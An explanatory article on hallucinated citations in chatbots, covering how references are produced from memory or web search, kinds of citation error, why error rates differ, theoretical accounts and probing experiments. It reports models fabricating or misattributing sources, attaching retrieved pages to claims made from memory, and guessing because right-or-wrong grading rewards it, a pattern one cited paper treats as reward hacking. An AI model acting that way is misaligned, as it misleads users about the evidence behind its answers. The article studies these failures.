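# Hallucinated citations in chatbots that answer from memory and chatbots that search the web

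## How a chatbot produces a citation, from memory or from a search

A hallucinated citation is a reference in a chatbot's answer to a source that does not exist, or one that misdescribes a real source. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write references when a user asks for evidence, and often unprompted. Some of the papers, court cases and web pages they cite do not exist. Others are real but have a different author or year from the one cited, or do not support the claim. Such references have appeared in student dissertations, conference papers and court filings.

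A chatbot can produce a reference in two ways, and the results may look alike. The model can write the reference from parametric memory, meaning whatever it can reproduce from its trained weights alone. Or it can use web search, a tool that puts retrieved pages or snippets into the model's context (the text it is processing) before or while it answers.

### One token at a time

Underneath a chatbot is a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the program again. A whole reference, from token $x_1$ to token $x_n$, therefore has the probability

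$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $c$ is the conversation so far. Nothing in the formula stands for truth. The weights, billions of numbers that training has fixed, contain no catalogue in which the program could look a paper up.

In *GHOSTCITE*, an audit of references in model output and in published papers, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that academic citations follow rigid templates, which a model can easily copy. A citation gives names, a title in the vocabulary of the field, a venue from a fairly short list, a four-digit year and often a DOI, the permanent code that a publisher registers for an article. A DOI consists of "10.", a number for the registrant, a slash and a string unique to the article. Training data contain the citation pattern millions of times, but a given paper's details may appear only twice or not at all. A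 model can therefore learn the beginning that a journal's DOIs share very well, but hardly learn the ending that identifies a particular article. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) call the resulting references "citation-shaped".

### A request answered from memory

If a user asks for a paper on watermarking source code and the chatbot doesn't run a search, the model generates a surname that is plausible for the field, then a matching co-author, a title that suits the request, and a journal that suits the title. Each token fits the tokens before it, so the citation is coherent whether or not the paper exists.

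If a famous paper's details appear often enough in the training data, the true reference is also the most probable one, and a chatbot answering from memory cites the paper correctly. It produces correct and invented citations by the same computation. It doesn't look up either kind, so the user gets no failed search as a warning.

The model could also write that it has no source to offer, which researchers call abstention. Abstention is one more possible continuation, and it appears only if its tokens are probable enough. When the user asks for a source after the answer is complete, that answer is already part of $c$, and the model produces a reference to match it, called an after-the-fact citation.

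### A request answered with a search

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe the search tools they offer developers in much the same way. According to Google, the model first assesses whether a search could improve the answer. If so, it writes one or more queries, the system runs them, and the model composes a reply from the results. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, this cycle can repeat several times within one request. Each citation in the final answer includes the page's address and title and up to 150 characters of the cited passage.

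A chatbot that searches the web should copy its references from the text it retrieves, but at several points it can still fill in words from what it learned in training.

Even with a search tool available, a chatbot can answer without searching and produce the whole citation from memory. OpenAI tells developers that the model may search or not, depending on the prompt, and Anthropic lists established facts and science fundamentals among the things that Claude answers directly. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with search switched on for the bibliographic entries of 931 named papers. The models searched for 97.4% of the entries, but GPT-5 skipped the search for 12.2% of the most popular papers.

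Two settings that the user may not notice can affect how a chatbot searches and reads. A reasoning mode is a setting or model variant that writes a long working-out before its answer. OpenAI's tool lets reasoning models open a page and search within it. A router selects which variant answers each message; ChatGPT gained one with GPT-5 in 2025. Two consecutive questions from the same user can therefore go to variants that search and read differently.

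The model then writes the search query, also from its weights. If it gets the title partly wrong, the search can return the wrong paper. Rao and Callison-Burch saw a similar problem when they gave the models an extra tool for looking up publishers' records. The lookups often failed to fix entries for the wrong paper because the query repeated the original mistake.

A chatbot that finds the right paper through a search may still not copy its details from the page. A search result may show a title and two sentences of abstract but no volume or page numbers, and the model can fill in the rest. Rao and Callison-Burch say that models commonly find the right paper and then rebuild the entry from memory. Their evidence is indirect, since the companies' interfaces do not show which details came from a page. It rests largely on a drop in accuracy, from 92.7% of bibliographic fields for popular papers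 to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, which the models had mostly not seen in training. Search engines probably account for some of that drop. GPT-5 did worse on AI papers from 2026 than on those from 2025, although its training data predate both, likely because search engines had not yet indexed the newest ones.

A chatbot that searches can also make a claim from memory and then attach a retrieved page as its source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization, when the model arrives at an answer without regard to the documents and then looks among them for support. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for it in *Cited but Unused*. They took a fact that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, typically a date, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model would give the replacement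 if it relied on the passages and the original if it relied on its weights.

Across six open models, all small by current standards, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the experimenters could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims carried a citation, about the same share as for claims that came from the passages. The pattern matters more than the exact percentages, because the share from memory depends on how absurd the planted falsehood is. On one model, it ran from 4.6% when the false date was a few years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

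*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested whether pasting four words from a claim into a passage that the model had not cited would move the citation to that passage. For the baseline model, the citation moved in 2.9% to 14.8% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The web address is the last place an error can enter. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, advises them to define what the model may cite and to validate citations before users see them. Its sample instructions tell the model to cite by marker and line range, and forbid citing anything without a marker. Software can then fill in the address from its own record, so the model doesn't have to generate it token by token and risk getting it wrong. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) suspect that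 systems that write long reports from many searches sometimes blend the patterns of several retrieved addresses into a new one, but they could not confirm this without access to the systems' internals.

### Fabricated, corrupted and unsupported citations

A fabricated citation refers to a work, case or page that does not exist. Xu and colleagues found one in a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The citation credits Alex Brown and James Wilson with "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", supposedly published in the *Journal of Software Engineering* in 2023. The work does not appear in Google Scholar, the computer-science index DBLP or other databases. Xu and colleagues concluded from the generic names and plausible journal that a language model wrote the citation, which is likely but unconfirmed. In practice, "does not exist" means that a thorough search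 found nothing. In the same audit, they found an untraceable reference that several papers cite, and they suspect it refers to an internal or restricted document.

A corrupted citation refers to a real work but gets one or more details wrong. When Rao and Callison-Burch asked Gemini 3 Flash for a well-known 2012 paper by Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec on social circles, it gave the right title, authors, venue and year. But it listed the pages in the proceedings as 539–547 instead of 548–556, a range of the right length that starts nine pages too early. Rao and Callison-Burch interpret this error as typical of parametric memory, although the model had web search switched on.

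An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not back the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots in longer conversations, gives an example involving SimpleQA, a published set of short factual questions. A model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the SimpleQA paper with every bibliographic detail correct, but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

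Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, rank the same three errors by how hard they are to detect. A database lookup exposes most fabricated references, corrupted ones require a field-by-field comparison, and unsupported ones require somebody to read the source. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) mainly distinguishes invented references from existing ones that do not fit their context, and treats them as separate problems for software. One case does not fit neatly into these categories. Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5 for a paper on relapse after kidney surgery and got a different paper by the same first author, from the same year and on the same disease. That reference passes an existence check despite being the wrong paper.

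### Why published error rates do not line up

Studies report rates of these errors from a few percent to more than 90 percent. Much of the spread comes from real differences between models and tasks, but some comes from researchers using different denominators.

Xu and colleagues judge each reference by its title alone. A reference passes if its title closely matches that of a real work, even if the year is wrong. Li and colleagues also judge each reference as a whole, but a reference fails if even one field, such as the year, is wrong. The computing-education study *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated only if it contains verifiably fabricated information. A reference with missing authors passes if the rest is correct and the work is identifiable.

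Rao and Callison-Burch score each bibliographic field separately and count a missing field as an error. Their models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of entries in the same output had no errors. If errors had been independent across the eight or so applicable fields in each entry, only about 23% of entries would have been error-free, so the errors must cluster in the same entries. Omissions made up 10.1 of the 16.4 percentage points of error, and *Testing Our Foundations* would not have counted most of those omissions as errors.

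Rao and colleagues count a link as hallucinated if it fails and has no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They use the archive to distinguish links that never existed from stale links, which once worked but no longer do. The archive is incomplete, so some stale links to real pages will be wrongly counted as hallucinated.

Fan and colleagues count a claim as failed if either its reference or its content fails, so one bad source can make several claims fail.

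Suppose a chatbot's answer about sleep in hospitals contains ten claims and five references. Each reference has five details: author, title, journal, year and link.

| Invented reference | What is wrong | Link | Claims resting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor 2016, "Night-time noise on surgical wards" | Nothing | Works | 1 |
| Lindqvist 2018, "Sleep after hip surgery" | Published in 2017 | Works | 3 |
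| Marchetti 2020, "Earplugs in intensive care" | Details correct, but the paper does not support the claims | Works | 3 |
| Haddad 2011, "Alarm fatigue among nurses" | Wrong journal | Stale | 2 |
| Carter 2023, "Adaptive lighting and patient sleep" | No such paper | Never existed | 1 |

The error rate of this one answer depends on the rule:

| What counts as an error | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
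| A reference whose title matches no real work | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| A reference with any wrong detail | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| A wrong bibliographic field (a stale link counts as correct) | 7 of 25 | 28% |
| A link that does not work | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| A link that never existed | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| A claim whose source is missing or does not support it | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| The same, or a claim whose reference has any wrong detail | 9 of 10 | 90% |

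The Marchetti reference misleads readers the most, because three claims cite a paper that does not support them. Rules that check only references, fields or links all miss this error. The Lindqvist reference is off by a year and would mislead almost nobody, but it accounts for three of the nine failures under the strictest rule.

Even with a common unit, the studies would not be comparable, because they also gave the models different tasks. Xu and colleagues asked for ten to thirty references in a given research field and let the model choose the papers. Rao and Callison-Burch supplied a title and the first one or two authors, and asked for the complete entry.

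## Theory: why training yields invented references

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn this base model into a chatbot, partly by rewarding some answers over others. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, later joined by two colleagues, have argued that both stages push a model towards plausible falsehoods, for different reasons.

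### Facts that appear only once

False statements in the training text can cause false output, but Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a well-calibrated base model would invent facts even if every training document were true.

They assume $n$ documents, sampled independently from a world that doesn't change, with at most one fact in each. The model generates text without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule lets you work out the unknown ones from the known ones. What somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, but an inequality such as 17 < 252395 isn't. False statements of the same kind must vastly outnumber the true ones. References fit this condition well, because there are far more plausible combinations of authors, title and journal than published papers. Given the training data, all statements that don't appear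 in it must also be equally likely to be true.

The proof also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to whole facts instead of single tokens. If a calibrated model generates each of a group of statements with probability $z$, those statements must have an average probability of $z$ in real text. Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration, since a model whose probabilities are systematically off could predict text better by correcting them.

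Now let $M$ be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by $n$. According to a classic estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, $M$ is close to the probability that the next document will contain a fact the training data lack. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements roughly that much probability in total. It can't tell which of them are true, and almost all are false, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share $H$ of false statements in the model's output satisfies

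$$H \;\ge\; M - \mathrm{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Mis}$ is the model's miscalibration, between 0 and 1, and $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones.

Suppose a million documents each mention one fact, and 200,000 of them mention a fact that no other document contains. Then $M$ is 0.2. Suppose also that there are a million falsehoods for every truth and that $\delta$ is 0.01. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.0062, so a perfectly calibrated model would produce falsehoods at least 19% of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.15, the minimum falls to about 4%. A program that only recited its training documents would never invent anything. The bound is consistent with this because the program gives no probability to the 20% of future documents with new facts, so its miscalibration is about 0.2 and the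 minimum is zero.

The bound can't be made much stronger, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model that produces falsehoods at a rate of at most $M$.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. This doesn't violate the bound, since miscalibration rose too. They found the size of the effect varied a lot between kinds of model, and they advise against using the bound to predict an exact rate.

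### References should be an easy case

Kalai and Vempala don't think their bound explains invented references. Researchers publish to be read, so a reference usually appears many times in the training data. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to turn up on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several publication indexes. They make an exception only for very recent papers. If they are right, $M$ is close to zero for references, and pretraining gives no statistical reason to invent them.

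But a model doesn't reliably learn a reference just because it appears more than once in the training data. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 referred to a real paper but had wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, but the median count was 818. Since only 15 references were correct, about a third of the 100 must have pointed to papers with more than 800 citations and still contained an error. The counts were lower when the model was trained, because Niimi collected them in October 2025, more than a year after the training data end, but most of these papers must still have appeared in the data far more than once.

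The result applies more to corrupted citations than to fabricated ones, since an invented paper has no citation count to compare. The prompt also made invention more likely. Niimi (2025) notes in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, an earlier paper on the same 100 references, that the prompt required formatted records with no explanation, which effectively ruled out "I don't know". The model could still leave individual fields blank.

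For rarely cited papers, the argument from repetition is even weaker. A title may appear on a CV, on a university page and in three indexes, while the page range appears in only one or two of those places. Companies also remove duplicate text before training, which can reduce several near-identical index entries to one. Kalai and Vempala mention this practice when they explain how a fact could appear only once in a web-sized corpus, but they don't apply it to references.

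Users also often ask for a paper that supports a particular claim, rather than for a paper's details. A paper may appear hundreds of times in the training data but be connected with that claim once or never, so learning that the paper exists is not enough to answer the question.

Kalai and Vempala suggest that models invent references because their capacity is limited. A model may have many more weights than there are articles in the world, but those weights must also store everything else it has learned. Niimi gives an example that fits this explanation. When asked for papers on a method of customer analysis, GPT-4.1 gave a reference that combined authors from one real paper with the opening of another's title and the name of a real journal. The model had evidently learned the pieces but not which of them belong together.

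Limited capacity therefore explains the errors in well-cited references better than facts seen only once in training do. But it is a much vaguer explanation, because neither Kalai and Vempala nor Niimi calculates how many references a model of a given size can hold.

### From generating to classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) combine both causes in one framework in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They open with an example close to a citation request, in which three chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation without searching the web. ChatGPT named the right university but got the title and year wrong. The other two chatbots got the university, title and year wrong.

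Their central result is that generating only valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Let $V$ be the set of valid outputs and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. The recognition task is to tell the two apart when half the items are drawn from $V$, as often as they occur in the training text, and half are drawn at random from $E$. Any language model can be used to do this by accepting each item that it would generate with a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejecting the rest.

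Consider the false items it accepts. Each makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. The other possible mistake is to reject valid items. A calibrated model gives the rejected region as much total probability as real text does. The valid outputs in that region can take up only a little of it, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest goes to falsehoods. Since valid items are half of the test, the factor of two appears again:

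$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2\times\text{classification error} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is a form of miscalibration measured only at the threshold. If a calibrated model would misclassify 10% of the items, it must generate falsehoods in about 20% of its output or more.

Researchers have studied the causes of classification errors for decades, and the inequality shows that the same causes lead to errors in generated text. One cause is arbitrary facts that follow no pattern. For these, Kalai and colleagues derive the once-seen bound again, this time for models that receive prompts and can abstain. Another cause is a model that is badly suited to its task. Their example is an old type of program that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" is too far back.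 On an equal mix of the two sentences, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, uses this second cause to explain invented references. Kalai and colleagues write that a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data would. This is the capacity argument, now supported by a theorem. The theorem yields a prediction for a given model only once someone has measured how badly that model classifies references, and the paper doesn't include this measurement.

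### How errors in single fields add up

A model that has learned a paper fairly well can still get the reference wrong, because every field has to be right. If a reference has five fields and each is 90% likely to be correct, independently of the others, all five are correct with probability

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Errors in different fields are probably not independent, though. A model will probably get every field right for a paper that appears thousands of times in its training data, but may get most of them wrong for one that barely appears. Suppose each field is 98% likely to be right for three-quarters of the references and 66% for the rest. The average is still 90%, but now 71% of references are fully correct. Without any assumption about how the errors are related, the share of fully correct references could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors fall in the same reference, to 90%,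 if every reference with one wrong field has all its fields wrong.

Because of how a model writes, an error in one field also makes errors in others more likely. A wrong first author, for example, makes a wrong co-author more likely, and errors did cluster in the entries that Rao and Callison-Burch scored. The 90% figure is also not realistic for every field. Niimi found that a paper needed many more citations for GPT-4.1 to reproduce its journal and page numbers correctly than to reproduce its title and first author.

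### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Post-training could in principle solve the problem by teaching the model to abstain whenever it is unsure of a reference. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

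If a reference has five independent fields, each with a 72.5% chance of being right, the whole reference has a 20% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, writing it earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0. If an error instead loses 3 points, writing it earns $0.2 - 0.8 \times 3 = -2.2$ points on average, so abstaining is much better. In general, with a penalty of $L$ points per error, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$.

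| Penalty for an error | Chance of being right needed to answer | Expected score at 20% | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | over 50% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | over 75% | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | over 90% | −7.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. The researchers therefore doubt that another hallucination benchmark would help much, because developers also choose between models by their scores on all the others.

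The *Nature* paper shows how much the choice of score can matter. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. O4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted one, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

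Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, and in February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They combined it with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score (Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61), which would have given developers a reason to leave it out. With a stated penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every score (Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55).

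However, the models didn't adapt well enough to the stated rule. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so each would have done better by never answering.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to citations. SimpleQA tests knowledge of facts, not references, and the other benchmarks mostly test skills such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. A habit of guessing learned from such benchmarks may well carry over to requests for a source, but Kalai and colleagues don't test that. Their experiment also changes the instructions but not the training, so it shows that models that guess do better under common scoring methods, but doesn't measure how many invented references those methods have caused.

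### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion of several writers that hallucination is inevitable, although the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper seems to support it. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Their theorem rules out only a model that is both calibrated and free of errors. Post-training can make a model less calibrated, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4. The theory therefore explains why base models tend to hallucinate, but it doesn't set a minimum hallucination rate for finished chatbots.

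Another explanation is that models hallucinate because they write one token at a time. After writing a surname, a model may have no true way to finish the reference. Kalai and Vempala reply that any probability distribution over whole documents can also be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so writing one token at a time makes no statistical difference. They allow that it may matter for real models, whose computation is limited. A model could still stop partway through a false reference and retract it, but they note that ordinary training text rarely contains such retractions.

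*Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, points out that the 2023 theory has no separate notion of truth. In that theory, a fact is anything that can occur in the distribution of documents that the training data come from. If that distribution includes papers with invented references, those references count as facts, and a model that repeats them isn't hallucinating by this definition. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by assuming that all the training text is true. Real training text contains falsehoods, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise error rates.

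Kalai and Vempala concede that their idealised assumptions could also make the bound too high, for instance if documents with several facts make a model less likely to hallucinate, or if facts are partly systematic. References are partly systematic. A journal's volume number usually follows from the year, so a model can work out some details that it never memorised. The theory best fits details that follow no rule, such as page ranges.

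Kalai and colleagues also see a limit to their remedy, because users rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A model that abstains sensibly when the question states a penalty for wrong answers may still guess when someone simply asks for a source.

### What the theory predicts about search

If models invent references mainly because their weights store them badly, looking references up should help a great deal. Kalai and Vempala also argue that it makes sense for a model to consult a database while writing, even if the database contains only the training data. They see no clear statistical reason for a model to make errors about a document in its context, because software could compare the output with the document and filter out the mistakes. The once-seen bound therefore doesn't explain why a chatbot garbles a reference when the right page is in its context.

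The grading argument gives less reason for hope, because it applies to any system, with or without search. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess still scores better than abstaining when a search finds nothing useful. Search should therefore make fabricated citations rarer overall, but they should persist where it fails, as it may for obscure papers or for claims that no paper supports.

Neither argument gives a rate for a chatbot with search, because the rate depends on steps the theory doesn't model, such as whether the chatbot searches and whether it copies what it finds. The theory also mostly doesn't cover unsupported citations. One could count them as errors in the 2025 theorem, but nobody has worked out the resulting bound. The theorem also doesn't show whether a model invents more references when it must add citations after the fact to support something it has already written.

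## Experiments on whether a model can recognise an invented reference

According to Kalai and colleagues' theorem, a calibrated model that is bad at recognising false references must also generate many of them. But a model that can recognise most invented references could still write them, and developers could then reduce these errors without teaching it new facts. Researchers have looked for the ability to recognise invented references in models' answers to follow-up questions and in the computation behind those answers.

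### Direct and indirect questions

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer-science topics. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for it in quotation marks found nothing. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and each agreed with at least 99 of the labels. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models invented 59.6% to 76.7%. All six models are now obsolete, so these rates matter less than how each model answered questions about its own titles.

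For the direct question, the researchers asked whether the paper exists in three different wordings, sampled ten answers to each and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. For the indirect question, they asked who wrote the paper in three separate sessions, then had the same model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped. The idea comes from police work, where detectives interview witnesses separately and compare their accounts. If a model's weights contain a paper's authors, it should give the same names each time, but if the paper doesn't exist, it has to make up names in every session and they will probably differ.

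In one example, a model twice confirmed that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists. When asked who wrote it, the model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

The researchers compared the methods by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real title gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For GPT-4, the indirect question and the plainest direct question worked almost equally well, at 0.878 and 0.887. Indirect questions worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, while neither kind worked well for the smallest. Averaging the two kinds of score gave the best result for every model.

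Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hallucination isn't entirely a training problem, because questioning the same model differently, without retraining it, can expose an invented reference. Rao and colleagues likewise think the result suggests that the model contains enough information to avoid the error but doesn't use it when generating references.

This may be too optimistic for references in general. The model had just produced the test's real titles from memory, so they were probably well represented in its training data. A model may be much worse at recognising an obscure paper that it would never have suggested.

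The indirect question also fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as its authors. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. If a model has learned a real title but not who wrote it, its answers vary and the paper looks invented. The test checks only whether a title exists, so it doesn't catch a real title cited with the wrong year or journal.

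### Repeating the whole request

Another way to look for inconsistency is to repeat the original request and see which references come back. Xu and colleagues did this with 13 models from 2024 and 2025 as a side experiment in their audit. For each request, they pooled the references from all the runs and calculated

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different titles}}{\text{total number of references}}$$

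separately for real and invented references. If 60 real references include 30 different titles, their stability is 0.5. If 60 invented references include 57 different titles, it is 0.05. GPT-5's averages were close to this, at 0.51 and 0.04. Real references were more stable for every model, with averages of up to 0.58, compared with at most 0.23 for invented ones. A score of 1 is out of reach, because a model that gave exactly the same list in each of four runs would score only 0.75.

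The real references that recurred most often were famous papers, such as those that introduced the image-analysis network U-Net and the 3D-graphics method NeRF. An obscure real paper may appear only once, as most invented ones do. No single cut-off would work for every model either, since DeepSeek's invented references (0.23) were more stable than the real ones from Microsoft's small Phi-4 (0.19). Xu and colleagues compare averages for whole groups of references, so their result doesn't show how reliably recurrence would identify an individual invented reference.

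### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

If a model has some information about the limits of its knowledge, researchers should be able to find it in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used the copy to form hypotheses about which features influence which others, then tested these by strengthening or suppressing the features in the real model.

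The researchers first asked Haiku which sport a given person plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise, Haiku apologised and said it had no definite record of him. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which the chat format seems to activate whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When Haiku was asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and it replied "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

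The same mechanism seems to explain a citation error. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the experimenters, Haiku answered that it couldn't confidently name one.

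Batson's name activated none of the "known answer" features the experimenters had identified, so nothing suppressed the default refusal. Karpathy's name activated several of them, though more weakly than Jordan's had, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features. Once the model had started to answer, a famous deep-learning paper was a plausible guess. Haiku eventually refused the question about Karpathy when the experimenters strongly suppressed the "known answer" features, and it invented an answer about Batson when they activated them.

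In this example, the model responded to whether the name was familiar, not whether it had learned any of the person's papers. If that is typical, invented references are most likely when a user asks about a well-known researcher whose papers the model has learned poorly. The default refusal should still work for unknown researchers.

It is unclear how typical the example is, because Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they present the successes. They also had to change the features far more than the features vary naturally. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, although the simple account predicts that it would. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

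There is broader evidence that models recognise names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found something similar in two of Google's open Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They found directions in the activations that respond almost exclusively to known names or to unknown ones, across all four categories. In the smaller Gemma model, one direction responds to the film "12 Angry Men" and another to the non-existent "20 Angry Men".

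Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of this model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the model refuse almost all of them, while removing it from the weights made the model refuse much less often. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The researchers had found the directions in the base model, before any chat training, so chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusals. This suggests that developers could make better use of that signal. However, Ferrando and colleagues did not test bibliographic references, and recognising a film title is easier than knowing which of a researcher's many papers supports a claim.

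### Signals of a wrong citation

Two studies from 2026 looked for signs that a citation itself is wrong. Both used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the text.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, write references from memory and checked each field against a database. They trained a separate probe for each field on the activations at that field's tokens. On topics it hadn't seen in training, each probe distinguished correct from incorrect entries well, with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92. But a probe trained on one field performed near chance on the others (0.46 to 0.59). This suggests that the signs of a wrong author in the activations differ from those of a wrong year.

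Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether a more general signal of truth could identify fabricated citations. He trained a probe on the activations of the open model Tülu 3 8B, using 4,026 true and false statements about general knowledge and science. The probe separated other statements of this kind with an AUC of 0.947, but did no better than chance on the model's own citations (0.434). A probe trained directly on real and fabricated citations reached 0.886 on citations from other questions. Its AUC was similar (0.895) when he tested it only on questions about obscure or non-existent works, so it wasn't merely separating easy questions from hard ones.

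Naboulsi doesn't conclude that the model can recognise fake citations. A probe can pick up any difference between the two groups, and invented references may, for example, have more generic titles or authors with more common surnames. He had planned to use a model with 70 billion weights, but lacked the money and used a compressed copy of the small one instead.

These results don't contradict Ferrando and colleagues' finding that one signal works for films, songs and cities, because a model can recognise a name without getting the details right. Haiku could recognise Karpathy and still get his paper wrong. The familiarity signal seems to be general but is a poor guide to whether a reference is correct. The probes for citations are a better guide, but they require access to the model's activations and must be trained on hundreds or thousands of checked references, apparently field by field.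 Users of commercial chatbots have neither that access nor the checked references.

Chen and colleagues also tried to prevent errors by altering the model. For each field of a reference, they identified between 30 and 224 neurons, out of 1.77 million, whose activity was associated with mistakes. Switching off the neurons for titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off those for authors raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. The same treatment lowered accuracy for years by 2 percentage points and for venues by 6. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gains amount to six or seven references each and could be due to chance.

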